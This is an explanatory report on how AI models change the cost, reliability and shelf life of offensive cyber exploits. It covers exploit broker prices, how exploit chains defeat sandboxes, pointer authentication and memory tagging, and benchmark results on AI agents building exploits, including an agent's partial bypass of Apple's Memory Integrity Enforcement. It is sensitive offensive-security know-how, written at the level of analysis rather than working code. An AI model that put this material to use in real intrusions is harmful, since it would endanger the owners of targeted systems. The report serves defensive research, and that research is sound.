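# How AI-assisted vulnerability discovery affects the cost and reliability of offensive cyber operations

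## What an offensive cyber operation needs

An offensive cyber operation is a deliberate intrusion into someone else's computer system. The intruder may want to copy information, watch a person or organisation, or break something. Governments run such operations for espionage, war and police work, and criminals run them for money.

Many of these operations depend on vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or hardware that let someone do what the system should forbid. Until recently, finding such flaws in good software and turning them into working attacks took scarce specialists many months. AI models now do a growing share of that work. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026), one unreleased model built five working attacks on major platforms in lab tests, each using several flaws. But software companies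 can use the same models to find and fix flaws first. An attacker's tools may therefore become cheaper to make but stop working sooner, and it is not obvious which effect is larger.

### One intrusion in outline

Ivanti Connect Secure is a gateway device that staff use to reach their employer's network from outside. *Edge Under Siege*, a study by the security company TrendAI of state-sponsored intrusions, puts the number in use at around 33,000, mostly in companies and government offices. The gateway is an attractive target because whoever controls it already has a foothold in the company or government network behind it.

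In mid-March 2025, a China-linked espionage group that analysts track as UNC5221 began breaking into these gateways through a flaw that Ivanti had fixed on 11 February. Gateways with the fix installed were safe from that attack. On the others, the group installed software written specifically for this device: a backdoor, an installer that restored the other components, and a tool that deleted selected log entries.

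A break-in gives an intruder only the permissions of the program or account it came through, so the intruder next has to gain more. In related intrusions, another group took a stored login from the gateway and used it to become administrator of the whole network. The intruders could then move to other machines and collect data from internal applications while posing as staff who had already logged in. An operation meant to cause damage would follow much the same path until the last step.

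The attackers used the exploit to get in. After that, they relied on stolen logins, custom software and care. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that a sophisticated attack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of labour. Making it easier to get in removes only some of those hours.

### From bug to operation

A bug is any mistake in a program. Many bugs do nothing worse than misplace a button or garble a date. A bug is a vulnerability only if someone can use it to get past a rule the system should enforce. An exploit is the code or input that uses a vulnerability to get a specific result, such as running a program on the target.

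A newly discovered bug can be far from a usable exploit. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), an Atlantic Council study that draws on about thirty interviews with exploit developers, officials and researchers, describes the questions that follow a discovery: whether the bug can do anything useful, whether the exploit works dependably, whether it might alert the victim, and whether it works on one version of the product or many. Answering them takes testing, during which the maker may find the same flaw and patch it.

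A single exploit rarely gives an attacker much access to a modern phone or browser, because the software has layers of protection. One common layer is the sandbox, which confines a program so that taking it over does not give control of the whole machine. Attackers therefore use an exploit chain, a sequence of exploits that each defeat one layer. By 2025, DeSombre Bernsen writes, attackers often needed a chain to achieve anything at all on an up-to-date business system. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that the security company XBOW, with AI help, took six days to combine three flaws into a chain that began in the Chrome browser and ended with code running on Windows. Google has since fixed all three flaws.

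The terms zero-day and n-day describe who knows about a vulnerability, regardless of its severity. A zero-day is unknown to the maker, so no patch exists. An n-day has already been disclosed or patched, but it remains usable against any system that has not received the update. In late September 2026, Apple fixed a flaw in CoreGraphics, a graphics component of its operating systems, after Meta's security team reported it (Kovacs, 2026, *Apple Patches Zero-Day Linked to 'Extremely Sophisticated Attack'*). The flaw was a zero-day until Meta reported it and an n-day afterwards. Apple did not bring the fix to older iPhones and iPads until October, so in the meantime their owners had no patch for a publicly known flaw (The Hacker News, 2026, *Apple Backports Fix for Exploited CoreGraphics Flaw to Older iPhones and iPads*).

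The patch gap is the time between a fix's release and its installation on a given system. It varies between machines, and attackers can do a great deal in that time. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article on a venture capital firm's site, describes a case that the monitoring company GreyNoise investigated. At the end of August 2026, four days after two flaws in a print-management server were disclosed, one operator set a few hundred AI agents to work on them. The agents started from an empty workspace, and the first real break-in came less than four hours later. GreyNoise eventually counted 395 compromised organisations, half of them schools, in 48 countries.

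Schools are rarely well-defended targets. A well-defended target runs current hardened software (software whose makers have removed flaws or made the remaining ones harder to exploit), patches within days, limits what each account can do and watches for intruders. Four days is short enough that the first two measures might not have protected everyone. The other two still work after an attacker has got in, so an operation can fail even when its exploit succeeds, for example if a defender notices a strange login an hour later.

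### Who attacks, and what they want from an exploit

Intelligence agencies and armed forces want secrecy above all. A zero-day suits them because nobody is looking for it. *Introducing the Half-Day*, written for the security firm Margin Research, attributes a zero-day's value to the assumption that only the supplier and the customer know it exists (d'Antoine, 2026). Secrecy also affects how they buy exploits. DeSombre Bernsen reports that some government buyers demand separate tests of how often an exploit fails, since a failed attempt can leave suspicious traces on the target. Some will not tell a supplier which product they want to break into, and others have bought a company's whole catalogue to hide their interest in one item.

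Police forces and their suppliers often work on phones that officers have already seized, so they have less reason to hide from the owner. They need a tool that works repeatedly on every phone of a given model, for as long as possible. *Уязвимость в iPhone нашли не для того, чтобы закрыть* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian news site SecurityLab, describes a lawsuit in this industry. Magnet Forensics, a Canadian company with more than six thousand public and private customers, sued a former contractor and the Spanish firm Paradigm Shift in July 2026. It accuses them of stealing its knowledge of a zero-day in two generations of iPhone chips. Paradigm Shift had published research on the flaw in June. Magnet says the publication drew Apple's attention and created a risk of a fix, which sharply cut the value of its tool to current clients.

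Criminals mostly want to reach many victims. In the summer of 2025 an extortion group using the CL0P name broke into the systems of many companies that ran Oracle's E-Business Suite, software for managing a firm's finances and operations. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's yearly review of zero-days, dates the exploitation to 9 August at the latest, weeks before Oracle had a patch, and reports suspicious activity from 10 July. In late September the group began emailing executives to say that it had their data. By then it hardly mattered to the group that the flaw would soon be public. Losing an exploit does little harm to a criminal who has already used it to rob hundreds of victims in a few weeks, but it is a serious loss for an agency that hopes to read one ministry's mail for years.

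Charrier and colleagues at Google counted 90 zero-days used by attackers in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. They attributed nine to financially motivated groups and at least ten to Chinese state espionage. For the first time, they attributed more to commercial spyware companies and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups. These figures include only flaws that attackers used before a public patch and that someone later detected, so a zero-day used carefully may never be counted.

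Exploits also pass between these groups. *Эсплойты уровня спецслужб пошли в тираж для охоты за кошельками пользователей Iphone* (Antipov, November 2026) reported that thieves were using iPhone exploits of spy-agency quality in bulk, in dozens of countries, to target cryptocurrency wallets.

### How attackers obtained exploits before AI

Some governments have their own teams, and the United States has highly capable ones, but even these increasingly buy from outside because the work takes so much skilled labour. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees estimated that one zero-day exploit for a widely used product takes six to eighteen months of full-time engineering. They guessed that thousands of people worldwide could do such work, but that only a few hundred could learn to do it well.

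A government can hire contractors. Large American defence firms such as RTX and L3Harris compete for these contracts and pass much of the work to small specialist companies, some of which sell a year's access to everything they find for a flat fee. A government without technical staff can buy a complete service from a spyware company, which combines exploits with surveillance software and promises to keep the service working for a set period. NSO Group's Pegasus is the best-known example.

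Intermediaries operate between the researchers and these customers. *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026) distinguishes brokers, who typically buy and sell single components, from resellers, who package whole products with training and support. Brokers are useful to spyware companies because a chain needs several parts that fit together, and few firms can produce them all. Brokers are also expensive. A former official of the White House's cyber office told DeSombre Bernsen that a researcher who does not know the market may sell a good bug for $100,000, and that the final customer may pay $750,000 to $1 million for it. Neither the researcher nor the customer can be sure that the broker has not also sold the bug to someone else.

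The deals are private, but some brokers publish the prices they offer. TrendAI collected their public price lists as of early 2026. The most complete list comes from Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates that sells to institutional clients. In the table, "zero-click" means the victim doesn't have to do anything, and "one-click" means the victim has to open a link.

| Buyer | Exploit or chain | Published price | Source |
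|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdfense | iPhone, zero-click chain | $5–7 million | TrendAI |
| Crowdfense | Android, zero-click chain | $5 million | TrendAI |
| Crowdfense | Safari on a phone, one-click chain | $2.5–3.5 million | TrendAI |
| Crowdfense | Chrome on a phone, one-click chain | $2–3 million | TrendAI |
| Crowdfense | Chrome on a desktop computer, chain | $1.5 million | TrendAI |
| Crowdfense | Firefox on a desktop computer, chain | $300,000 | TrendAI |
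| Crowdfense | Cisco or Fortinet network device, single exploit | $100,000 | TrendAI |
| Pwn2Own contest, 2023 | Phone, full chain | $250,000 | TrendAI |
| Pwn2Own contest, 2024 | Browser, full chain | $85,000–200,000 | TrendAI |

TrendAI runs Pwn2Own, a public hacking contest whose winners report their flaws to vendors so they can be fixed. TrendAI estimates that Crowdfense pays roughly twenty to forty times as much as Pwn2Own for a phone exploit chain, and that most of the premium is for secrecy. Vendors have also raised their rewards. *Apple's Bug Bounty Program* (Schneier, 2025) quotes Apple's announcement of a $2 million reward, which bonuses can more than double, for exploit chains comparable to those in commercial spyware.

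Advertised prices for phone exploits rose steeply in the decade before AI entered the trade. In 2016 the broker Zerodium tripled its top iPhone price from $500,000 to $1.5 million, according to Reisinger (2016) in *How to Make $1.5 Million Hacking the iPhone and iPad*. By 2019 it was offering $2.5 million for an Android chain and $2 million for an iPhone one, according to CERT-EU (2019), the computer security team of the EU institutions. Crowdfense's ceiling rose from $3 million in 2019 to $9 million in 2024. The $9 million figure, from SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*, covers attacks by text message and is higher than anything in TrendAI's list. The Russian broker Operation Zero made the highest offer, with a range of $200,000 to $20 million reported by Paganini (2023) in *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day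 exploits*. All of these are advertised offers, mostly ceilings, and a broker pays nothing until someone delivers an exploit, so they are better evidence of which targets are hard than of what anyone has paid.

The criminal market looks quite different. *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (Antipov, 2026) summarises a study by the Russian security company BI.ZONE of listings on underground forums from January to October 2026. Microsoft products were the target in 32% of the offers and the website software WordPress in 15%, nearly always through add-ons by other developers. Some deals closed in under six hours. Only a quarter of the sellers claimed that their exploit worked on current versions, and nobody has checked the claims.

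### What an AI agent does when it searches code

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it open files and run programs. To search for vulnerabilities, it reads part of the target's code and guesses at a flaw, such as a function that omits a necessary check. It then writes a test and runs it on a copy of the program. If the program misbehaves, the agent tries to find out whether the fault is useful. Otherwise, it revises its guess or moves to another part of the code. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher quoted in Willison's *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026), thinks this work suits language models unusually well. Much of the search is pattern matching, and the models have learned from vast amounts of source code and the whole public catalogue of known kinds of flaw. An attempted exploit also either works or fails, so the agent gets a clear result to learn from without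 a human judge. And because an agent does not get bored, it can continue after weeks without success, when a person would probably stop, for as long as someone pays for the computing.

### Cost, reliability and shelf life

Casey Ellis argues in *What Is a Bug Worth?* (2026) that a vulnerability has no price of its own. A defect, a single exploit, an exploit chain and lasting access are four different goods. Each is worth less to a buyer as it costs more to find, combine and maintain, as the risk of exposure grows, and as time passes. AI can change three quantities in this account independently of one another.

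Cost is the money and labour that go into finding a vulnerability, then building and testing the exploit or chain. Reliability is how often the exploit works on a real target without crashing it or raising an alarm; for a whole operation, it is how often the attacker achieves their goal. Shelf life runs from the moment an exploit first works until a patch, a redesign or exposure ends its use. The agents that attacked the print servers needed little shelf life, because they used a flaw that was already public and only had to stay unpatched on enough machines for a few days. A spy agency's exploit chain for phones may have to work at the first attempt and stay secret for years. Using AI to halve the cost of building that chain doesn't help the agency if another AI finds one of the flaws it relies on within a month.

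## What software hardening takes away from attackers

Hardening creates the layers of protection that force attackers to build exploit chains. A software maker can harden a program by removing flaws, blocking the use of the flaws that remain, or containing the damage when an exploit works.

### Three kinds of hardening

Of the ways to harden software, removing a flaw sets attackers back the most. Every exploit built on that flaw stops working on machines that have the fix, and the attacker has to find another flaw. AI now lets some software makers remove many flaws at once. In April 2026 Mozilla released a version of Firefox with fixes for 271 flaws that it had found with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic at first gave only to selected organisations. Anthropic's *Defend at the pace threats now demand* puts this at more than twenty times Mozilla's monthly average. The total gives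 little indication of how many usable flaws Firefox still has, which is harder to determine.

Many of the flaws that attackers value most are memory errors, and memory-safe programming languages prevent most such errors automatically. In a memory error, a program reads or writes outside the memory it should be using, or keeps using memory after giving it up. An attacker who can trigger one on purpose may be able to change data that the program trusts, and so take the program over. The older languages C and C++ leave it to programmers to avoid these mistakes. Consumer Reports' *Apple’s New iPhone Memory Protections Safeguard Devices Against Sophisticated Attacks* gives two examples of memory-safe languages, Swift, which Apple introduced in 2014, and Rust, which Android has used since 2021. Rewriting old code is slow, and Apple uses Swift for new code and selected rewrites, so a lot of older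 code stays unchanged.

The second kind of hardening leaves the flaw in place and gets in the way of using it. Security engineers call such a protection a mitigation. Three of them matter here:

- Address randomisation puts a program's code and data in a different part of memory each time it starts. Most exploits of memory errors need to know where something is, so the attacker must first find out.
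- Pointer authentication protects stored memory addresses, which programmers call pointers. The processor adds a signature to an important pointer and rejects the pointer if someone has altered it.
- Memory tagging gives each piece of memory a secret tag. A program has to present the matching tag to use that piece, and if it presents the wrong one, it crashes.

With any of these defenses in place, the attacker still has a flaw but needs something else to exploit it, often a second flaw that reveals a secret.

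Containment limits what an attacker gains when an exploit succeeds. Sandboxes restrict the damage from a single program, and separated privileges apply the same idea to a whole system by giving each program and account only the permissions its job requires. A working exploit then gives the attacker very little access, and the attacker needs another exploit to reach anything valuable.

### Why a browser or a phone takes a chain

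Without blocking or containment, one memory error in a browser could be enough to run an attacker's program with all the permissions of the person using it. In today's Chrome, a malicious web page starts inside V8, the engine that runs JavaScript. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) explains that V8 has a small sandbox around the memory that holds a page's objects. An attacker who escapes it controls roughly one browser tab, which runs inside a second sandbox. Beyond that is the operating system, with its own accounts and permissions. This is why XBOW needed three flaws to get from a web page to running code on Windows.

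Leaked attack tools show the same structure on phones. In 2025, Google's analysts recovered a complete kit for breaking into iPhones that its developers had apparently named Coruna. A customer of a surveillance company had used it first, then a suspected Russian espionage group, then thieves operating from China. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) lists 23 exploits that make up five full chains. Sorted by the job each one does, they show how little of the work goes into the first break-in. (The kernel is the core of the operating system, which controls everything else on the device.)

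| Job in the chain | Number of exploits in Coruna |
|---|---|
| Take over the part of the browser that handles web pages | 5 |
| Defeat pointer authentication | 5 |
| Leave the browser's sandbox | 2 |
| Gain higher privileges, up to control of the kernel | 6 |
| Defeat an extra layer that guards memory even from the kernel | 5 |

On a phone with no mitigations or containment, attackers would have needed only the five exploits in the first row. The other eighteen exist to get past those defenses. Both sandbox exploits target versions of iOS 16, so chains for other versions presumably escaped the sandbox another way.

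The table of versions in Google's report also shows how removing flaws affects such a kit. Each of the five browser exploits covers a range of iOS versions that ends where Apple fixed the flaw, so the developers needed a new flaw for the next range. They used five flaws to cover the versions released between September 2019 and December 2023. The kit does not work against current versions of iOS. It also quits if it detects that the phone is in Lockdown Mode, an optional high-security setting. Google gives no reason for this. The exploits may not have worked in that mode, or the developers may not have wanted to risk using them on someone who expects to be attacked.

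A second kit, DarkSword, used six flaws against iOS 18.4 to 18.7. ThaiCERT's *DarkSword iOS Exploit Kit Used in iPhone Data Theft Campaign* (2026) traces the attack from the Safari browser past the sandbox to the kernel, where the attackers could install software to steal data. One flaw was used only to bypass pointer authentication, and two others were alternative ways in through the browser. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026), one group of attackers started with one of these browser flaws, added the other within days to cover newer versions of iOS, and kept the same modules for the rest of the chain. If an attacker can swap one memory error for another like this, fixing a single flaw removes one part of the chain and leaves the rest usable. Apple had fixed all six flaws by iOS 26.3.

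### Impossible and laborious protections

Some protections, if they work as designed, make an attack impossible no matter how much time or luck the attacker has. Others can still let an attacker through, but only after extra work, waiting or failed attempts.

A programming language that prevents reads outside the right piece of memory comes close to making that kind of attack impossible. Address randomisation only makes attacks harder, because it depends on a secret that an attacker can sometimes guess or learn. Many protections are hard to classify as one type or the other. A sandbox is supposed to be a firm boundary, but it is software and has flaws of its own. Pointer authentication also looks like a firm rule, yet Coruna's developers defeated it five times, and Apple has acknowledged a weakness in its first version that let attackers work out valid signatures. A protection therefore makes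 an attack impossible only as long as nobody finds a mistake in the protection itself.

The distinction matters more now because, as Anthropic's *Claude Mythos preview* (April 2026) argues, AI most weakens the protections that work by making attacks laborious, since a model can search tirelessly. Such a protection may have worked for years only because getting past it took an expert three tedious weeks, and few experts wanted to do that work. The report also describes the model turning public descriptions of flaws into working exploits with no human help, which used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks for each flaw.

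The best public data on this come from *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave AI agents 898 real, known flaws in three kinds of software, along with an input that triggered each flaw, and asked for exploits that ran code the system should have forbidden. Agents had two hours per flaw. The researchers first turned the standard protections off, then turned them on and repeated the tasks in which the agents had succeeded. Each cell in the table shows the number of successes without protections, followed by the number with them.

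| Model | Ordinary programs | Chrome's V8 engine | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |

The protections stopped most of the exploits the agents could otherwise produce, but they were less effective against stronger models. Four weaker models produced a combined 38 exploits without the protections and none with them. The share of exploits that survived was about 6% for GPT-5.4, 18% for GPT-5.5 and 29% for Mythos Preview, so a test against GPT-5.4 alone would have suggested that the protections stop nearly every exploit.

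That pattern supports the claim that AI is wearing down existing protections, but it is weaker evidence that tirelessness is the reason. All the agents were equally tireless and had the same two hours. In the round without protections, GPT-5.4 averaged 444 model calls per task against Mythos Preview's 289, but succeeded about a third as often. Persistence helped only when a model was good enough to choose useful next steps. Wang and colleagues also gave two models six hours per flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 made nearly all its progress in the first thirty minutes and then stalled at about 15 exploits, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after the second hour.

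The results don't show whether protections that are laborious to defeat gave way more often than firm ones, because the researchers switched on all the standard protections for each kind of software together. The V8 tasks had address randomisation and the engine's sandbox, while the ordinary programs had randomisation and a check for overwritten memory. If agents mainly defeated the laborious protections, the sandbox should have made V8 exploits harder to keep. With protections on, Mythos Preview kept 45% of its V8 exploits but only 23% of its exploits for ordinary programs, while GPT-5.5 showed a slight difference the other way. Some of the V8 flaws were also in the sandbox itself, which makes that part of the test easier than it sounds.

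*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested AI agents on V8 alone, with every protection that ships in the engine switched on. It divided exploitation into 16 steps to show where each model stopped. The agents received 41 known flaws and the patch for each. All eight public models could usually reach the faulty code, and several could gain some control inside the engine's sandbox. Of these, only GPT-5.5 got out of the sandbox, and only with one flaw. Mythos Preview got as far as running its own code with 18 of the 41 flaws. That count rose to 21 when Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic included a second set of runs, in which the test software prompted the model to keep going or to finish up. The V8 sandbox had therefore looked like a real barrier to AI until a more capable model attacked it.

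Success in this test gives an attacker control of only one browser tab, and they would still have to escape Chrome's outer sandbox. Since these results were recorded in May 2026, an unreleased Anthropic model has built complete attacks on Chrome, Safari and Windows in laboratory tests, so the May figures are better read as a minimum for what AI models can do.

### Where the search takes place

Some protections add work that an attacker can do in private. An AI agent can study its own copy of a program and crash it a thousand times without alerting the victim, and AI makes this kind of work much cheaper. Other protections force the attacker to try something that may fail on the victim's own device, and a faster model can do little to reduce that risk.

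Suppose an attacker has to guess a secret value, with a one in sixteen chance of being right each time, and every wrong guess crashes the app. The attacker should expect about fifteen crashes before the first success. Those crashes take only a few seconds in the attacker's own lab, but on a diplomat's phone they leave fifteen entries in a log, and the owner may well notice. Two of the programs that attackers installed with DarkSword delete crash reports from the phone, so at least some attackers worry about such traces. But those programs are installed only after the attack succeeds, so they can't remove the traces of a failed attempt that never leads to an infection.

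Laboratory tests tend to leave out the consequences of failed attempts. In ExploitGym, the agents could reset the target to a clean state and try again within the time limit. This is a fair way to measure skill at building exploits, but it will overstate how much AI weakens a protection that depends on the attacker having few attempts.

### Memory Integrity Enforcement

Some parts of Apple's newest protection are firm barriers, while others make attacks more laborious, and both Apple and outsiders have tested it. Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) is meant to stop attackers from using memory errors. It came out in September 2025 with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air, and Apple later brought it to Macs with the M5 chip. According to Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, every known spyware chain against iPhones has relied on such errors, as have the chains against Windows and Android.

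The first of MIE's three parts is a set of allocators, the software that assigns memory to programs. They keep different types of data apart, so an error involving one type is less likely to reach something useful to an attacker in another. But they can only separate memory in blocks of 16 kilobytes, and many pieces of data are much smaller.

Memory tagging protects the smaller pieces of memory. Neighbouring pieces get different tags, so the processor stops a program that runs past the end of one piece into the next. When a program releases a piece and the system reuses it, the piece gets a new tag, and anything still using the old tag can't access it. The processor checks each tag immediately, whereas in some other versions it can check a moment later, which gives an attacker a brief chance to act before the program is stopped.

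The third part keeps the tags secret, because a tag gives no protection if an attacker can read it. Apple points to published research in which outsiders learned the tags on Google's Pixel phones, and says it designed its own chips so that tags can't leak in that way. Another leak comes from the way processors guess ahead to save time. Apple could not close it entirely without slowing the device too much, so it made the leak impractical to use. Apple estimates that an attacker would typically need 25 or more separate leaks of this type to succeed more than 95% of the time. This protection works by making an attack laborious, while Apple mostly presents the system as a firm barrier, so a tireless attacker might look for a way in here.

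Apple's attack team worked against MIE from 2020 to 2025, at first on paper and later on prototype hardware. It took real exploit chains that spyware makers had used and tried to make them work on protected devices. Apple published results for six. MIE stopped all six, mostly at an early stage, and the team could not repair any of them by substituting other flaws. The failed substitutions make this stronger evidence than six blocked attacks alone, because DarkSword's users had shown how easily one browser flaw could replace another on devices without MIE. The team also tried recent flaws that it thought were most likely to remain usable under MIE. A few did, such as errors that stay inside a single piece of memory, but Apple describes them as rare and too unreliable to build on.

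This is still Apple's account of its own product. Nobody outside the company can check how hard the team tried, and the tests ended before models like Mythos Preview existed.

The evidence on Coruna and DarkSword is thinner. Calif, a small security research company, reports that, according to Apple's research, MIE disrupts every public exploit chain against modern iOS, including those two kits. Apple's own September 2025 article names neither kit, and Google did not describe them publicly until six months later. Even without MIE, the kits could not have worked on the protected phones. Coruna works only up to iOS 17.2.1 and DarkSword up to 18.7, and the new phones came with iOS 26, according to SecurityWeek's *Apple Unveils iPhone Memory Protections to Combat Sophisticated Attacks*. The claim must therefore mean that MIE would break the kits' methods even if someone updated them to use new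 flaws. This is plausible, given Apple's results with the six older chains.

### An exploit that survived it

Calif was the first to show publicly that an attacker could bypass MIE on a Mac. One of its researchers, Bruce Dang, found the flaws on 25 April 2026. A second specialist joined two days later, a third built the tools, and by 1 May they had a working exploit for macOS 26.4.1 on an M5 machine with MIE protecting the kernel. The exploit used two flaws and took an attacker from an ordinary user account to full control of the computer. Calif reported the work to Apple in person and announced it on 14 May. Daring Fireball covered it the same day in *Aided by Mythos Preview, Researchers Announce MacOS Kernel Exploit* (2026).

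Mythos Preview helped find the flaws and assisted throughout. Calif says the model found them quickly because they belonged to familiar types, but that it had more difficulty getting past a new protection on its own, and the human experts helped with that. The work therefore took a week for a very good model and several very good people together, and it isn't possible to say how long the same people would have taken without the model.

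The exploit works only if the attacker already has an account on the machine or can run a program there. A remote attacker would first need at least one other exploit, and possibly several. Calif also targeted a Mac, while Apple's main concern was the iPhone, where apps run under tighter restrictions. Calif's exploit roughly matches the ones among Coruna's 23 that raise an attacker's privileges, but Calif did not build the ones that break into the browser or escape the sandbox.

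Comparing Apple's five years with Calif's one week is unfair to Apple, because Apple had to protect a whole operating system and Calif needed only one gap. Calif says it found that gap by accident. The title of its August conference talk refers to building on the ashes of 100 vulnerabilities, which suggests that many other flaws did not lead to a working exploit. If so, MIE achieved most of what Apple intended.

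The exploit may have bypassed MIE without revealing a weakness in MIE itself. *Memory Integrity Enforcement Exploit* (2026) reproduces a comment by an outside analyst, writing as ironPeak, who argues that MIE worked exactly as designed. According to ironPeak, every tag was correct, and the mistake was in trusted code that MIE does not check. But a later account of the same exploit names different flaws, so ironPeak's explanation remains unconfirmed.

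### The attempt with Kimi K3

That later account comes from a test of whether an AI agent could do the work without the experts. In July 2026 Calif challenged other researchers to rebuild its exploit from the known flaws. Matt Suiche, a security researcher, gave the job to an agent running on Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without its developer's supervision. He reviewed the agent's progress and told it when it was wasting time, but left the technical choices to it. He published the agent's own report of the attempt in *Calif MIE, Part I* (Suiche, 2026).

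After five days, including 43 hours of active work, the agent had not gained full control of the machine, but it could read some of the kernel's memory and change small amounts of it. It checked these results in several independent ways. It twice changed one of the system's security settings, after which the machine became unstable. On nine restarts it worked out where address randomisation had placed the kernel, but it couldn't do this reliably enough to complete the attack. It spent two days on that problem and was still restarting the machine and trying again when the report came out.

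The agent also found two more direct routes to control closed. Pointer authentication blocked one, and the other ended at memory that even the kernel can't freely change. In this one case, at least, those protections led the agent to give up on both routes, while address randomisation only prolonged its search because each restart offered another chance.

Anthropic's argument would partly predict this, but the tireless agent still had not succeeded. In its report, the agent blames its own habits. It looked for a systematic solution to a problem that was largely a matter of luck, and it took many restarts to accept that a method might work only one time in twenty. The agent also says that the remaining work required no new insight, but this is its opinion of its own unfinished work and deserves some caution.

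Kimi K3's failure is weaker evidence about MIE itself. The agent worked mainly on a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running inside a real one, and it is unclear whether memory tagging was active there. The virtual machine also had less activity than a real Mac, which made the kernel's location harder to find. Calif's team had a different model, real hardware and years of experience, and it chose which flaws to exploit. With so many differences, the gap between the team's success in a week and the agent's partial success in five days can't be attributed to the model.

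### How to recognise a true barrier

One failed attack is weak evidence that a protection works, since the next attacker may be better or luckier. A more useful test is whether success rises with effort. If a protection only adds work, an agent should succeed more often when given more hours, attempts or computing power, whereas a true barrier should keep success near zero. Researchers could test this by taking a fixed set of flaws, turning on one protection at a time and repeatedly doubling the agent's resources. ExploitGym could support such a test because it has separate switches for its protections, but Wang and colleagues have so far published the six-hour results only for runs without protections.

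The test would also have to include stronger models and human experts. Claude Opus 4.6 did no better with extra hours on tasks where Mythos Preview kept improving, so when one model stops improving, that may only show the model's own limits. In May 2026, the V8 sandbox would have passed the test against nearly every public model but failed it against Mythos Preview.

A good second test is whether new flaws can restore an exploit chain that hardening has broken. Apple's team was right to ask this about new memory errors, because a real attacker would try the same thing. Independent researchers should repeat that work with current AI and publish how many flaws they tried, as well as which ones worked. Without that number, readers of an announcement can't tell whether one flaw in two worked or one in a hundred, and the difference greatly affects the cost of the next exploit.

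What follows Calif's exploit will be the most informative evidence about MIE. If Apple fixes the two flaws and researchers then struggle to find another pair, MIE will have made a common type of attack rare. If similar exploits keep appearing every few weeks, MIE will mostly have added to the attacker's workload, and AI can do much of that work. A remote chain built on memory errors that worked against an up-to-date iPhone 17 would be much stronger evidence against MIE than any number of exploits that start from an account on a Mac. If no such chain becomes public, that would be harder to interpret, because the people most likely to have one would keep it secret.

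## What AI does to the cost of finding and exploiting flaws

Calif's team did several jobs in the week it spent on its Mac exploit, and AI does not make all of them cheaper by the same amount. Anyone who builds an exploit chain has to pay for five kinds of work:

- finding flaws in the target's code
- confirming that each flaw is real and that an attacker can reach it
- building an exploit that gets something useful out of the flaw
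- joining several exploits into a chain
- testing the chain on the versions and machines that the attacker wants to break into

Published costs for AI-assisted hacking range from roughly $4 to $40,000, partly because some cover only one of these jobs and others cover nearly all of them, and partly because some targets are far harder than others.

### Finding a flaw

The $4 figure comes from Xint, a company that sells AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* tested whether seven publicly available models could find one critical flaw in Chrome's V8 engine. The flaw was not in the models' training data, so none of them could have recalled it. The best model from eight months earlier ran for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding it, while the most successful recent one found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. The models still could not find the flaw in May 2026, but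 finding it cost $43 in July and about $4 in September.

The failed run cost $14 an hour and the successful one almost $20, so the newer model was cheaper overall only because it needed much less time.

Xint knew that the flaw was there, which a real attacker would not. An attacker would also pay for the searches that find nothing, which Xint's $4.24 leaves out. The test covered only one flaw, which may be of a kind that newer models recognise easily, and Xint has an interest in reporting a dramatic number. The test is decent evidence that finding flaws is getting cheaper, but it gives little indication of what an attacker would spend to find the next one.

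*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of what a search costs. Anthropic's team first had the model rank each file in a project by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Separate agents then searched different files, starting with the most promising, and a final agent checked whether each reported flaw was real and mattered. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, a run costing less than $50 found the most serious flaw discovered there, a 27-year-old bug that let a remote attacker crash the machine.

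But the team made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, at a total cost of just under $20,000, and could not know beforehand which would succeed. The other runs produced several dozen more findings. If "several dozen" means forty, the average finding cost about $500. An attacker who needed the worst flaw in OpenBSD would still have had to pay for the whole search, and could have used the flaw to crash the machine but not to take it over. A similar search of FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing library, took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000. It found a 16-year-old flaw that years of automated testing had missed, although the researchers think it would be hard to exploit.

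A search of one well-tested project therefore cost $10,000 to $20,000 in the spring of 2026. That is more than a thousand times Xint's figure, but still much less than an expert would earn in the half year they might spend on the same code.

### Confirming it

Confirming a flaw is easiest when software can do it. For memory errors, developers can run the program with a tool that raises an alarm when the program touches memory it shouldn't. When Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found, all of them turned out to be real. Logic flaws are harder to confirm because the program runs without any error but lets someone do what its designers meant to forbid, such as log in without the right password. Whoever checks for one has to know what the designers intended.

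Agents can't always demonstrate a flaw even when it exists. The benchmark project SEC-bench tested GPT-5.4 on 103 flaws in V8, asking for a proof of concept, which is an input that demonstrates the flaw. According to SEC-bench's *OpenAI Codex (v0.115.0) + GPT-5.4 (xhigh)*, the model produced verified proofs of concept for 39 flaws, output that failed verification for 17, and nothing for 47. Some successful attempts cost as little as $1.87, while others cost around $18.

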